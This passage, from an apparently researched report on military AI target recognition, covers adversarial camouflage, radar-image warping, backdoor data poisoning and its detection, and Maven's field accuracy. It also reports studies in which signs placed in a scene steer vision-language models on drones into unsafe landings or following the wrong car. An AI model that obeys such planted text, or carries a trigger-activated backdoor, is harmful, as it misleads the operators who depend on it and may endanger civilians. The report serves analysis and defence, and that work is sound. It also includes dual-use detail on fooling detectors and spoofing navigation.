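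Two studies apply the same idea to soldiers' clothing. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute presented at a military communications conference, uses a computer to tune only the arrangement of coloured cells in a fixed camouflage palette. On computer-generated people wearing a forest palette, the detector's average precision was 60% with a random arrangement and 29% with the tuned one. The effect carried over to other versions of the same family of detectors, with an average drop of 37 points. Repainting the tuned arrangement in a different palette removed most of the effect, which suggests that fading or mud could do the same, but the researchers have not yet printed the pattern.

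In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a shirt and trousers with a pattern designed to hide the wearer from detection models, then used a drone to film a person wearing them. They report that the clothing kept working outdoors as the pose, angle and distance changed. In their digital tests, success against other detectors varied widely with the model used to design the pattern. A pattern designed against Faster R-CNN hid people from that detector 93% of the time and from seven others between 40% and 96% of the time. A pattern designed against YOLOv8 worked only 14% of the time on YOLOv9, its direct successor. An enemy who doesn't know which model a drone carries may get either result.

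Weather can make a detector less accurate even without an attack. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and brightness changes to test images without patches, their detector's average precision fell from 56% to 34%.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, so it works at night and through cloud. Most published tests of recognition on such images use MSTAR, a public dataset from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that shows ten types of vehicle.

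In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on MSTAR, and each classified between 96% and 99.7% of the test images correctly. They then warped the images slightly, bending the background more than the vehicle. When they had white-box access to the models, the warping turned an average of 79% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Eight earlier attack methods did this to 70% to 74%.

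They chose the background because the models depend on it. Maps of which pixels influenced the answer showed that the ground around the vehicle mattered more than the vehicle itself. This is the shortcut problem again, and it makes the high test scores less impressive because the models may partly be recognising the test site.

Nobody has yet carried out this warping in the real world, where the attacker would have to distort an image that exists only inside the enemy's radar processor. Zhang and colleagues concede that this remains difficult but suggest that jamming with false echoes might work. For now, their result is better evidence that the models have learned shallowly than that radar satellites are under threat.

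### Corrupting the training data

An attacker can also corrupt the training set so that the finished model contains an error of the attacker's choosing. This is called data poisoning, and its most worrying form is the backdoor. Suppose someone adds a few hundred pictures of launchers with a small painted mark, all labelled "truck". The model learns to associate the mark with trucks. It still recognises unmarked launchers, so it passes an ordinary test, and in wartime the enemy can paint the mark on real launchers so that the model classifies them as trucks.

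Armed forces are exposed to backdoor attacks because they train recognition systems on images of things an opponent controls, and because they buy data and pretrained models from outside suppliers. Testing a model on held-out images won't reveal a backdoor unless some of those images happen to contain the mark that triggers it.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested a way to find the poisoned pictures. A trained network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, $h(x)$, before it chooses a label. The defender takes all the training pictures labelled "truck", calculates their average $\bar h$, and finds the direction $v$ along which they differ most. Each picture then gets the score

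$$s(x)=\big((h(x)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

Real trucks form one cluster. Launchers that the network treats as trucks only because of a mark tend to form another some distance away, so they get high scores. The defender deletes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains. On small everyday photographs, with 5% or 10% of a class poisoned, this method removed most of the poisoned pictures and largely disabled the backdoor.

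The method also deletes some good pictures, because the defender has to guess how many to remove. This is a bigger problem for military data than for everyday photographs, because an army may have only a few dozen pictures of a rare launcher, and a genuine picture from an unusual angle can look like an outlier. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that a careful attacker can also make the clusters overlap.

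### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, gives only partial protection and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In Mądry and colleagues' original experiments on small colour photographs, it raised accuracy under attack from about 4% to 46% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95% to 87%. That loss is a serious drawback for a targeting system if most of the images it processes are unaltered.

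In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three networks in this way on MSTAR radar images. The networks misclassified between 2% and 8% of clean images, and between 16% and 25% of images that an attacker had altered within the limits used in training. *ARMOR* gives no figures for the same networks with ordinary training, so the loss of accuracy on clean images from this method is unknown.

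Defences protect less well against a different kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues applied adversarial training to one of their models and then tried nine attacks on it. Eight established attacks still succeeded 44% to 50% of the time. Their own warping attack, which changes the image's shape rather than its brightness, succeeded 63% of the time, down from 82% without the defence. They also tried compressing the image before recognition and averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies, but the warping attack still succeeded about 79% of the time against either defence.

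The training is slow. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran ten rounds of attack on each picture before the network learned from it, which multiplies the computing roughly tenfold. Robust networks also tend to be larger, which is a drawback on a satellite or small drone but mostly avoidable. The team cut one network from 228 megabytes to 12.5 by deleting its less useful parts and storing its numbers less precisely, and its accuracy under attack fell only from 75% to 73%. On a chip comparable to those used in space, the fastest version of another network ran five times faster than the original, but its accuracy under attack fell further, from 76% to 71%.

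Printed patches require other defences, such as software that looks for the patch and covers it. Shrestha and colleagues did not test such defences, but they suspect that patches designed for real printers will be harder to find. Some of these defences look for unusually fine detail, and printable patches have less of it. Woo and Lee suggest comparing successive video frames, since a car that is detected in some frames but not others is suspicious.

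### Written signs that mislead drones

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. Researchers are trying them as the decision-making part of drones and robots because they can cope with situations that nobody programmed for. They can also recognise writing in an image, and they sometimes treat it as an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by putting a sign in the scene, a technique called physical prompt injection. Older detectors are immune to this attack because they do not process text.

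In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. They assumed an attacker who knows the drone's task and standing instructions and can practise on the model, but can't see its internal workings. On images they hadn't used to design the signs, a sign made GPT-4o choose an unsafe rooftop for an emergency landing 71% of the time and follow the wrong car 91% of the time. Without a sign, it never made either error. InternVL made these errors 22% and 15% of the time without a sign, and 52% and 67% with one.

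The wrong-car case is the kind of misidentification that matters in targeting. The drone was searching for a patrol car from a particular police force. Placing a sign with that force's name on a civilian car was enough to make the model misidentify it as the patrol car.

When Burbano and colleagues connected the landing system to a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the safe roof without the sign, but landed on the unsafe one in 92% of runs with it. The physical test used a small wheeled robot with another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o wrongly commanded the robot to drive on in 4% of trials without a sign and about 90% with one. Its written output included the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. InternVL made the same error in 17% of trials without a sign and 54% or 42% with one, depending on where the sign stood.

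To work, a sign has to be well worded as well as visible. In the landing task, poorly worded signs fooled GPT-4o only 6% of the time, even after the researchers tuned the colours. Better-worded signs fooled it about 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in tuned colours. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so a bystander or an analyst might see a sign without understanding it.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who knows less. This attacker does not know what the user has asked the model to do and cannot probe the deployed system. They still report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation across ten models, and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera. Neither study tested an attack on a military system, and both attacks relied on the model alone making the decision. A drone that checked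 the model's answer against a map or an ordinary obstacle sensor would be harder to divert.

### Whether newer general models escape the problem

Most of the models in these experiments are old. YOLOv3 came out in 2018 and GPT-4o in 2024. There is some evidence that larger models with broader training may be less vulnerable. In simulation, Lou and colleagues' camouflage reduced average precision from 90% to 74% on one large general-purpose detector and from 94% to 67% on another. The same camouflage had left YOLOv3 almost unable to detect the camouflaged objects. But they had designed it against YOLOv3, and an attacker with access to the larger models might be able to design camouflage that works better against them.

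Generality can also bring new weaknesses, as the written signs show. Shrestha and colleagues tested one model, CLIPSeg, that looks for whatever the user describes in words. An ordinary, untuned design printed on the roof made it lose about a third of the vehicles it had found. It was also sensitive to the wording of the request. It found enough vehicles for a test when asked for "a car", but when asked for "a vehicle seen from above" it located none accurately enough to count. CLIPSeg is neither recent nor specially trained for overhead images, so these results are a reason for caution about this type of system but don't measure how well the best current ones perform.

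Burbano and colleagues note that vision-language models may give different answers to the same picture and request on different tries. This matters for a drone, which examines the same vehicle repeatedly from slightly different positions. If each look carried an independent 3% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in five looks would be 14%. Software can correct an occasional error by combining several looks but, as with combining several sensors, only if the errors are independent. Errors caused by a decoy or misleading sign are not independent, because the decoy or sign is in every frame.

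## Accuracy measured in military tests

Laboratory experiments use public models, so the most direct evidence about military systems comes from armed forces' own tests, but they have published very little of it. Nearly all the publicly known figures are American. These figures came out through officials' remarks and press reports, which usually left out the number of images and the rules for counting an error.

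### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It was right only about 25% of the time when it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described the result publicly, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

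The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not an earlier test score. Simpson found that confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces may have plenty of imagery from one angle and almost none from others. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes only a test. The test is good evidence that accuracy can fall this far without any warning from the software, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

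### What is public about Maven

More figures exist for Maven, several of them from *Project Maven* (2026), a book for which the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson conducted hundreds of interviews. Two reviews, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026), repeat these figures. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a figure from the software's first combat trials. The best-known figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Livingstone repeats them, as do Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

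| Date | Task and conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | People, vehicles and buildings in drone video, one week into combat trials | About 80% accurate | Trajectory Magazine |
| From late 2017 | Drone video for special operations troops in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Not stated | The same models in two countries | 70% success in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy* |
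| After 2022 | Detections in Ukraine | Ten false detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |
| 2024 | Identifying objects, overall | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Kane and Chaudhry |
| 2024 | Identifying objects in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Livingstone |

These numbers don't form a trend, because the tasks differ and the definitions of success probably do too. The two earliest results could both be correct. Suppose a video contains 100 people and vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 clouds, trees and rocks. It has found 80% of what was there, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong. Early versions of Maven made such mistakes, labelling clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, trees as people and rocks as buildings. The troops in Somalia at first disconnected the software as useless, but later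 found that it could sometimes help. During one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

The clearest public military example of distribution shift is the fall in success rate between Afghanistan and the Philippines. The rate fell by more than half when people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose appearance had changed because their turrets had been blown off.

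Only the 2024 data in the table compare the software with people. They come from evaluations in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that did most to bring Maven into targeting. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the training data were skewed towards deserts and that the software's success rate dropped elsewhere. The later articles all rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. No one has published a figure for analysts in bad conditions. People also see less in fog, so the 24-point gap between the software and analysts might widen or narrow in such conditions.

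No newer accuracy figure for Maven is public. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August 2026, after the 38-day campaign against Iran, had to rely on the 2024 data. They note that the gap between software and analysts may since have closed, widened or reversed. It would be a mistake to quote 60% as Maven's accuracy today, because image recognition has improved so fast. Kane and Chaudhry also assert that nobody inside the programme can say how many identifications in the Iran campaign were correct, a claim outsiders cannot confirm.

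Recognition software on board drones seems to be further behind. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones the US was developing for a war with China. Developers adapted Maven models to run on drones and trained them on large amounts of data about Chinese ships. In 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson blames much of the trouble on late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting one model to many kinds of drone, so poor recognition is only part of the explanation.

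### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Two programs with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. In a hypothetical test of 100 launchers and 100 trucks, program A finds 60 of the launchers and never flags a truck, so a commander using it would miss 40 launchers. Program B finds all 100 launchers but also flags 40 trucks, which the commander might then attack. Both programs are 80% accurate, because each labels 160 of the 200 vehicles correctly.

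The number of false detections per square kilometre is more useful for judging reviewers' workload. At Maven's reported rate in Ukraine, searching a strip of front 100 kilometres long and 10 deep would produce 10,000 false detections. Checking each for one minute would take 167 hours, not including the time spent checking real targets.

An overall figure also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in the 2024 evaluation showed bad conditions and Maven got 30% of those right. To reach 60% overall, it must have got 67.5% of the others right. In a winter campaign where three-fifths of the pictures are bad, the same software would score

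$$0.4\times 67.5\% + 0.6\times 30\% = 45\%.$$

The comparison with analysts is hard to interpret because Maven's advantage is speed. *Point, click, destroy* recounts a case in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven, shown the same video later, took less than one second. An analyst with unlimited time may be more accurate than the software but still do worse when there are thousands of images to get through.

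In practice the software and a human reviewer work together, and nobody has published their combined accuracy. With the 2024 figures, if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6.4% of objects (0.40 × 0.16). A reviewer who always knew which one to believe would then be right 94% of the time, while one who accepted every software proposal would be right 60% of the time, which is worse than working alone. Kane and Chaudhry therefore want experiments that measure how closely operators check recommendations at wartime speed, as well as tests of the software alone.

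The accuracy a targeting system needs depends on who else is in the area. Manson describes an argument she heard for accepting more errors at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave a declared war zone, most of what remains is hostile, and software that can only detect that something is there may be good enough. The argument depends on a high base rate of hostile ships, so it fails if a fishing boat or a friendly ship has stayed behind, and it doesn't apply in a city.

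### Testing resistance to deception

The public accounts of these tests don't mention an opponent trying to fool the software. DARPA took up that problem in its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Its manager, Bruce Draper, described the programme to FlightGlobal in 2020 as an attempt to build the theory needed to find weaknesses in AI systems and to work out which properties make them robust.

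Draper explained that image models rely heavily on fine texture, such as the ridges on bricks, so disrupting a surface's texture can fool them even when it wouldn't fool a person. The two defences he named were adversarial training and combining camera images with data from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). In the same year DARPA also asked for ways to attack image recognition systems that require no knowledge of their training data or design.

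GARD's main public products were tools for testing. In December 2021 DARPA released Armory, a test bed for running attacks against defences, along with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, and a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Researchers could then compare defences on equal terms, which had been difficult when each team chose its own attacks. There is no public figure for how much more robust any fielded targeting system became as a result.

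### When the model changes after the test

Armed forces have traditionally tested a weapon once before accepting it. This works for shells because each is nearly identical to the next, but a recognition model may change within days. When Maven did badly in Ukraine in early 2022, the US team gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, so any accuracy figure from before the invasion described models that were no longer in use. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use there.

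Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well, and a small loss is hard to detect. Suppose accuracy in one kind of terrain falls from $p_1=60\%$ to $p_2=55\%$. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, testers need about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 1{,}500$$

labelled pictures for each version, and as many again for every other terrain. They can manage with fewer if both versions label the same pictures. But if a developer sees those pictures too often, the model ends up fitted to the test. Federal guidance on buying AI accordingly says that agencies should keep test data away from the vendor and make them resemble the conditions of use.

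Analysts' decisions to accept or reject detections could provide a running check on the software between tests. They show how often its flags are right, as long as the analysts look carefully, but not how many launchers it missed, because nobody reviews an object the software never flagged.

Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the Pentagon initially funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. As a result, officials couldn't hold vendors accountable for what the vendors delivered each week. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. They have also given several vendors small contracts so they can test the products before buying more. Officials at NIST told GAO that universal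 AI tests do not yet exist, because AI services are too varied and complex.

### Thirty days to deploy, and few people to test

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of June 5 repeated the deadline, which mainly affects the language models that now work alongside Maven's image recognition. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum made assurance (checking that a system is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars but named no office to do this work and gave it no funding. They welcome the memorandum's orders for standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts.

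A short deadline is reasonable if new models arrive every three months, because a six-month evaluation would end after the model it tested had been replaced twice. Troops would meanwhile be using an older model that may be worse. This is a reason to test faster, but that needs more staff, and the offices that might do the testing have been losing people. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational test office roughly in half in May 2025. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

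The Pentagon's digital and AI office has a division for Responsible AI, the department's term for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), published on October 14, found that the division has staffing and coordination problems. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. By then the department had counted 378 uses of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The council still has no charter, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the division's vacancies during a reorganisation.

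GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven said they would monitor their system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three didn't know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified any operational risks. The Air Force reported that it could not see enough of the data and algorithms inside its contractors' proprietary models, and the Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. GAO warns against generalising from ten cases, and because these findings measure oversight, they don't show how accurate the systems are. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

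Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon should provisionally approve new models as safe for its networks, because the review can take more than a year and by then the model has changed. But they would still require independent testers to compare every version of a model with human analysts on classified data before a targeting cell uses it. Congress has authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. By August 2026 all three deadlines had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

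## Camouflage, decoys and false signals in combat

In Ukraine, both armies try to fool each other's recognition software every day, unlike in the published American tests. In 2023, Russia began using drones that can steer themselves onto a target, and Ukraine followed in 2024. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from interviews, combat videos and manufacturers, so it is more detailed than the test data but harder to check.

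### How a drone attacks without its radio link

Most strike drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) craft, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming breaks this link by flooding its frequency with radio noise. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a radius of 200 to 300 metres. An ordinary FPV drone flying at 100 km/h takes seven to eleven seconds to cross that distance, and its pilot cannot control it during that time.

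A widely used Ukrainian add-on, the VGI-9, gets round the problem like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area while watching an on-screen reading of the radio signal. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out the other side.
2. The pilot searches for a target and confirms it by eye in an enlarged part of the picture.
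3. The pilot switches on the lock before the drone comes within range of the jammer. From then on the onboard computer flies the drone.
4. If the link survives, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for instance towards thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone carries on alone.

Another module, from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and draws a red square around the chosen vehicle. One algorithm tracks the vehicle in the video, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the vehicle's outline.

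Following a target is easier than recognising one, because the software doesn't need to know what a tank is. In the simplest design it stores the patch of picture inside the square, $T$, and looks for the most similar patch in each new frame:

$$u_t=\arg\max_{u\in W_t} s\big(T,\,I_t(u)\big).$$

Here $I_t(u)$ is the patch at position $u$ in frame $t$, $s$ measures similarity, and $W_t$ is a search window around the target's expected position. The drone then turns to centre $u_t$ in its view.

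This method has two weaknesses. It always finds a most similar patch, even when the target has vanished, so the software will follow something unless its designers set a minimum similarity score. The software also has to update the stored patch, because the target grows in the picture as the drone approaches. If an update includes part of the hedge beside a truck, the software may gradually start following the hedge.

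Some systems therefore combine tracking with recognition. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his guidance software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles and would adjust his aim to a car from two or three kilometres away. This corrects poor aim, but it could also move the aim to the wrong car.

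### Where the lock breaks

A distant vehicle covers very few pixels. If the vehicle is $L$ metres long and $R$ metres away, and the camera's picture is $W$ pixels wide with a viewing angle of $\theta$, the vehicle's length in pixels is roughly

$$n=\frac{WL}{2R\tan(\theta/2)}.$$

A seven-metre truck 500 metres away is five pixels long in a picture 720 pixels wide taken with a 90-degree lens. A 20-degree lens would make it 29 pixels long but show the pilot much less of the surroundings. Differences in cameras may explain why published ranges disagree. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat and two in the best conditions. If the software needs the truck to be 15 pixels long, a drone with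 the wide lens has to fly to within about 170 metres of it, and jamming may cut the pilot's link before then.

Smoke or trees can hide the target partway through the approach. If smoke blocks the view for half a second, a tracker running at 30 frames a second loses 15 frames, and a truck doing 60 km/h moves about eight metres, more than its own length. When the view clears, the best match in the search window may be the truck behind it. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so the best match could be a friendly vehicle, and a tracker that compares only image patches cannot distinguish it from an enemy one.

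Video from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War counts this among several reported glitches in the Lancet's automatic mode. The video doesn't show the cause, but a tracker that drifted onto a better-matching patch of the image would behave this way.

Moving targets are harder for both pilots and software. CSIS reports video delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. An onboard tracker avoids that delay but must still follow a target that bounces and turns. A pilot whose brigade had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles on rough ground. The technology has since improved. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk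 front* (Okunev, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Hornet, a cheap American fixed-wing drone, held its lock on drivers who sped up or swerved.

Camouflage causes problems before a drone has a target to lock onto. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no data, and "targets" could mean everything on the battlefield or only what the drones flew over. Still, he sells such drones, so he had little commercial reason to understate what they can do. He thought automatic targeting worked well in massive offensives, when armies leave their equipment uncovered. A success rate from an offensive would therefore poorly predict results on a front where troops have dug in.

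Both armies also adopted a simpler answer to jamming, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. The spool is heavy and the cable snags on trees, which slows the drone and makes it easier to shoot down. But jamming can't break the connection, so the pilot can still turn the drone away at the last moment, which is impossible once a drone has lost its link.

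### Decoys, tyres and striped trucks

Camouflage makes recognition software miss real targets, and decoys give it false ones. CSIS reports that both armies set out inflatable tanks and dummy artillery, which confuse software and human operators alike. It also says AI can spot decoys that deceive the human eye. Both claims may be true of different decoys, but CSIS cites no test of either. It does report that developers constantly retrain their models on new battlefield pictures as the other side changes its disguises.

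A decoy that looks right in one photograph may fail against an opponent who watches for a week. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone by itself, and that a decoy also had to imitate a real aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). A missile cannot make such checks in its last seconds of flight, so cruder tricks might work on it. Russia has painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at its Engels air base and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. It has also repainted its Black Sea warships. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes large black areas of infrared-suppressing paint that would break up a ship's silhouette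 and keep an image-matching missile from recognizing it.

In the best-known case, Russia began laying tyres on the wings and fuselages of its bombers in 2023. At about that time Ukraine was receiving Storm Shadow missiles, whose infrared seekers compare the scene ahead with stored images of the target. The War Zone argued that the tyres were meant to disrupt this comparison, while others thought they might offer some physical protection against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings.

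Moore's remark does not confirm The War Zone's theory, although the publication took it as official confirmation. She was talking about models that search overhead images, and she did not cite any missile that had missed. Her practical concern was that retraining is too slow. If it takes six months to retrain a model to handle tyres on aircraft wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day.

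In mid-2026, while Ukraine was sending Hornets and similar drones against roads far behind the front, Russian troops began painting supply trucks with black-and-white zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", so that it no longer looks like the model's training images. The model would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to learn to recognise them, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A swirling version soon appeared. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys' Radionavigation Laboratory at UT Austin, presents the trucks as a case of brittleness.

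Ukrainian soldiers have dismissed the stripes. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), a regimental commander insisted that they would not save a single truck from burning, and a Hornet operator told Okunev that the Russians should keep painting. These remarks are weak evidence that the stripes fail, because an operator would have good reason to say the same even if the stripes did fool the software.

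The experts and the soldiers may both be right. A Hornet's software can flag a vehicle, but the operator places a cursor on it and confirms the attack. Stripes may stop the software from flagging the truck, but Humphreys notes that a person sees through them easily. Once the operator has placed the cursor, the strong contrast probably makes the truck easier to track. A burning striped truck therefore doesn't show that the stripes failed against recognition software. Stripes would protect a truck best from a drone that had no operator and relied on an ordinary camera. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) adds that much depends on whether the drone also has a thermal camera and whether the paint hides heat.

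Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not extend what it has learned to school buses, so developers can't simply make the software more tolerant of odd-looking vehicles. The Hornets look for targets on roads that civilians also use, and a model that classes trucks as military whatever their paint may also misidentify more civilian vehicles. A narrower model protects civilians better but is easier to fool with paint.

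### Jamming, spoofing and false positions

Jamming blocks a signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. The difference matters most in satellite navigation, where a receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with noise. A spoofer sends imitation signals with altered timing, which cause the receiver to calculate a plausible but wrong position. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no fix, but a spoofed one may report a good fix with a small margin of error, much as a recognition model can give a high confidence score for a picture unlike any in its training data.

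Ukraine's defence ministry says satellite signals are so often degraded or spoofed that its long-range drones navigate by camera, comparing roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures (quoted in Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia has made the same change, and relays a Ukrainian adviser's warning about it. Camera navigation takes away the radio signal that an enemy could spoof, but it is brittle too, because snow, floods or shelling can make the ground look different from the stored pictures.

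A false position does the most harm when other systems rely on it. A drone usually calculates a target's coordinates by adding the target's measured offset to its own position, so if its own position is wrong by one kilometre, the target's coordinates will be too. Even if the drone has a sharp image and correctly identifies a launcher, the coordinates it reports may be those of a village.

Fusion software can make this worse, because it gives more weight to sources that claim more accuracy. The standard way to combine two estimates of the same position, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with stated errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, is

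$$\hat{x}=\frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2+x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

Suppose a drone's satellite receiver reports an error of 5 metres and its camera navigation reports an error of 50. If a spoofer shifts the satellite position by 1,000 metres, the combined estimate is 990 metres off because the camera has almost no influence on it. The software still reports an error of about 5 metres.

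Good software compares the two estimates before combining them. A simple check would catch a gap of 1,000 metres, which is about 20 times what the stated errors would allow. But a patient spoofer can move the position a metre at a time and stop while the gap still looks plausible. The check also shows only that the sources disagree, so the software needs a third source to tell which one is wrong.

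Ships give a public example of false signals, because most large vessels broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), an unencrypted radio service meant to prevent collisions. In June 2017, satellite receivers on more than 20 ships in the Black Sea placed them at an airport, so the ships unintentionally broadcast false positions. In June 2021, public tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. Somebody had apparently put invented reports into the tracking data, which would not require any fault on board. A better receiver would help only in the first case. Radar or a satellite picture could expose either kind of false position if somebody checks before it spreads to other databases. Once it has spread, several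 displays may show the same false position based on a single report.

Ukraine's systems depend on many outside reports. The armed forces increasingly require drones to feed their data into shared maps such as Delta, which also takes in intercepted conversations and soldiers' group chats. Civilians can report passing missiles and drones through a phone application called ePPO, and their reports appear on air-defence officers' maps within two to seven seconds. CSIS notes that users must prove their identity through a government service, which makes it harder for an enemy to submit reports from invented witnesses. However, verified users can still make mistakes, and there is no time for anyone to check their reports before they reach the map.

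### What the hit rates can show

Onboard guidance should, in principle, let a drone survive jamming that would defeat an ordinary one, because the drone no longer needs its pilot. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his unit "simply could not hit" one distant target, apparently a tank, without it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which kept its target after losing the signal. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that the technology has largely solved the jamming problem, on FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026.

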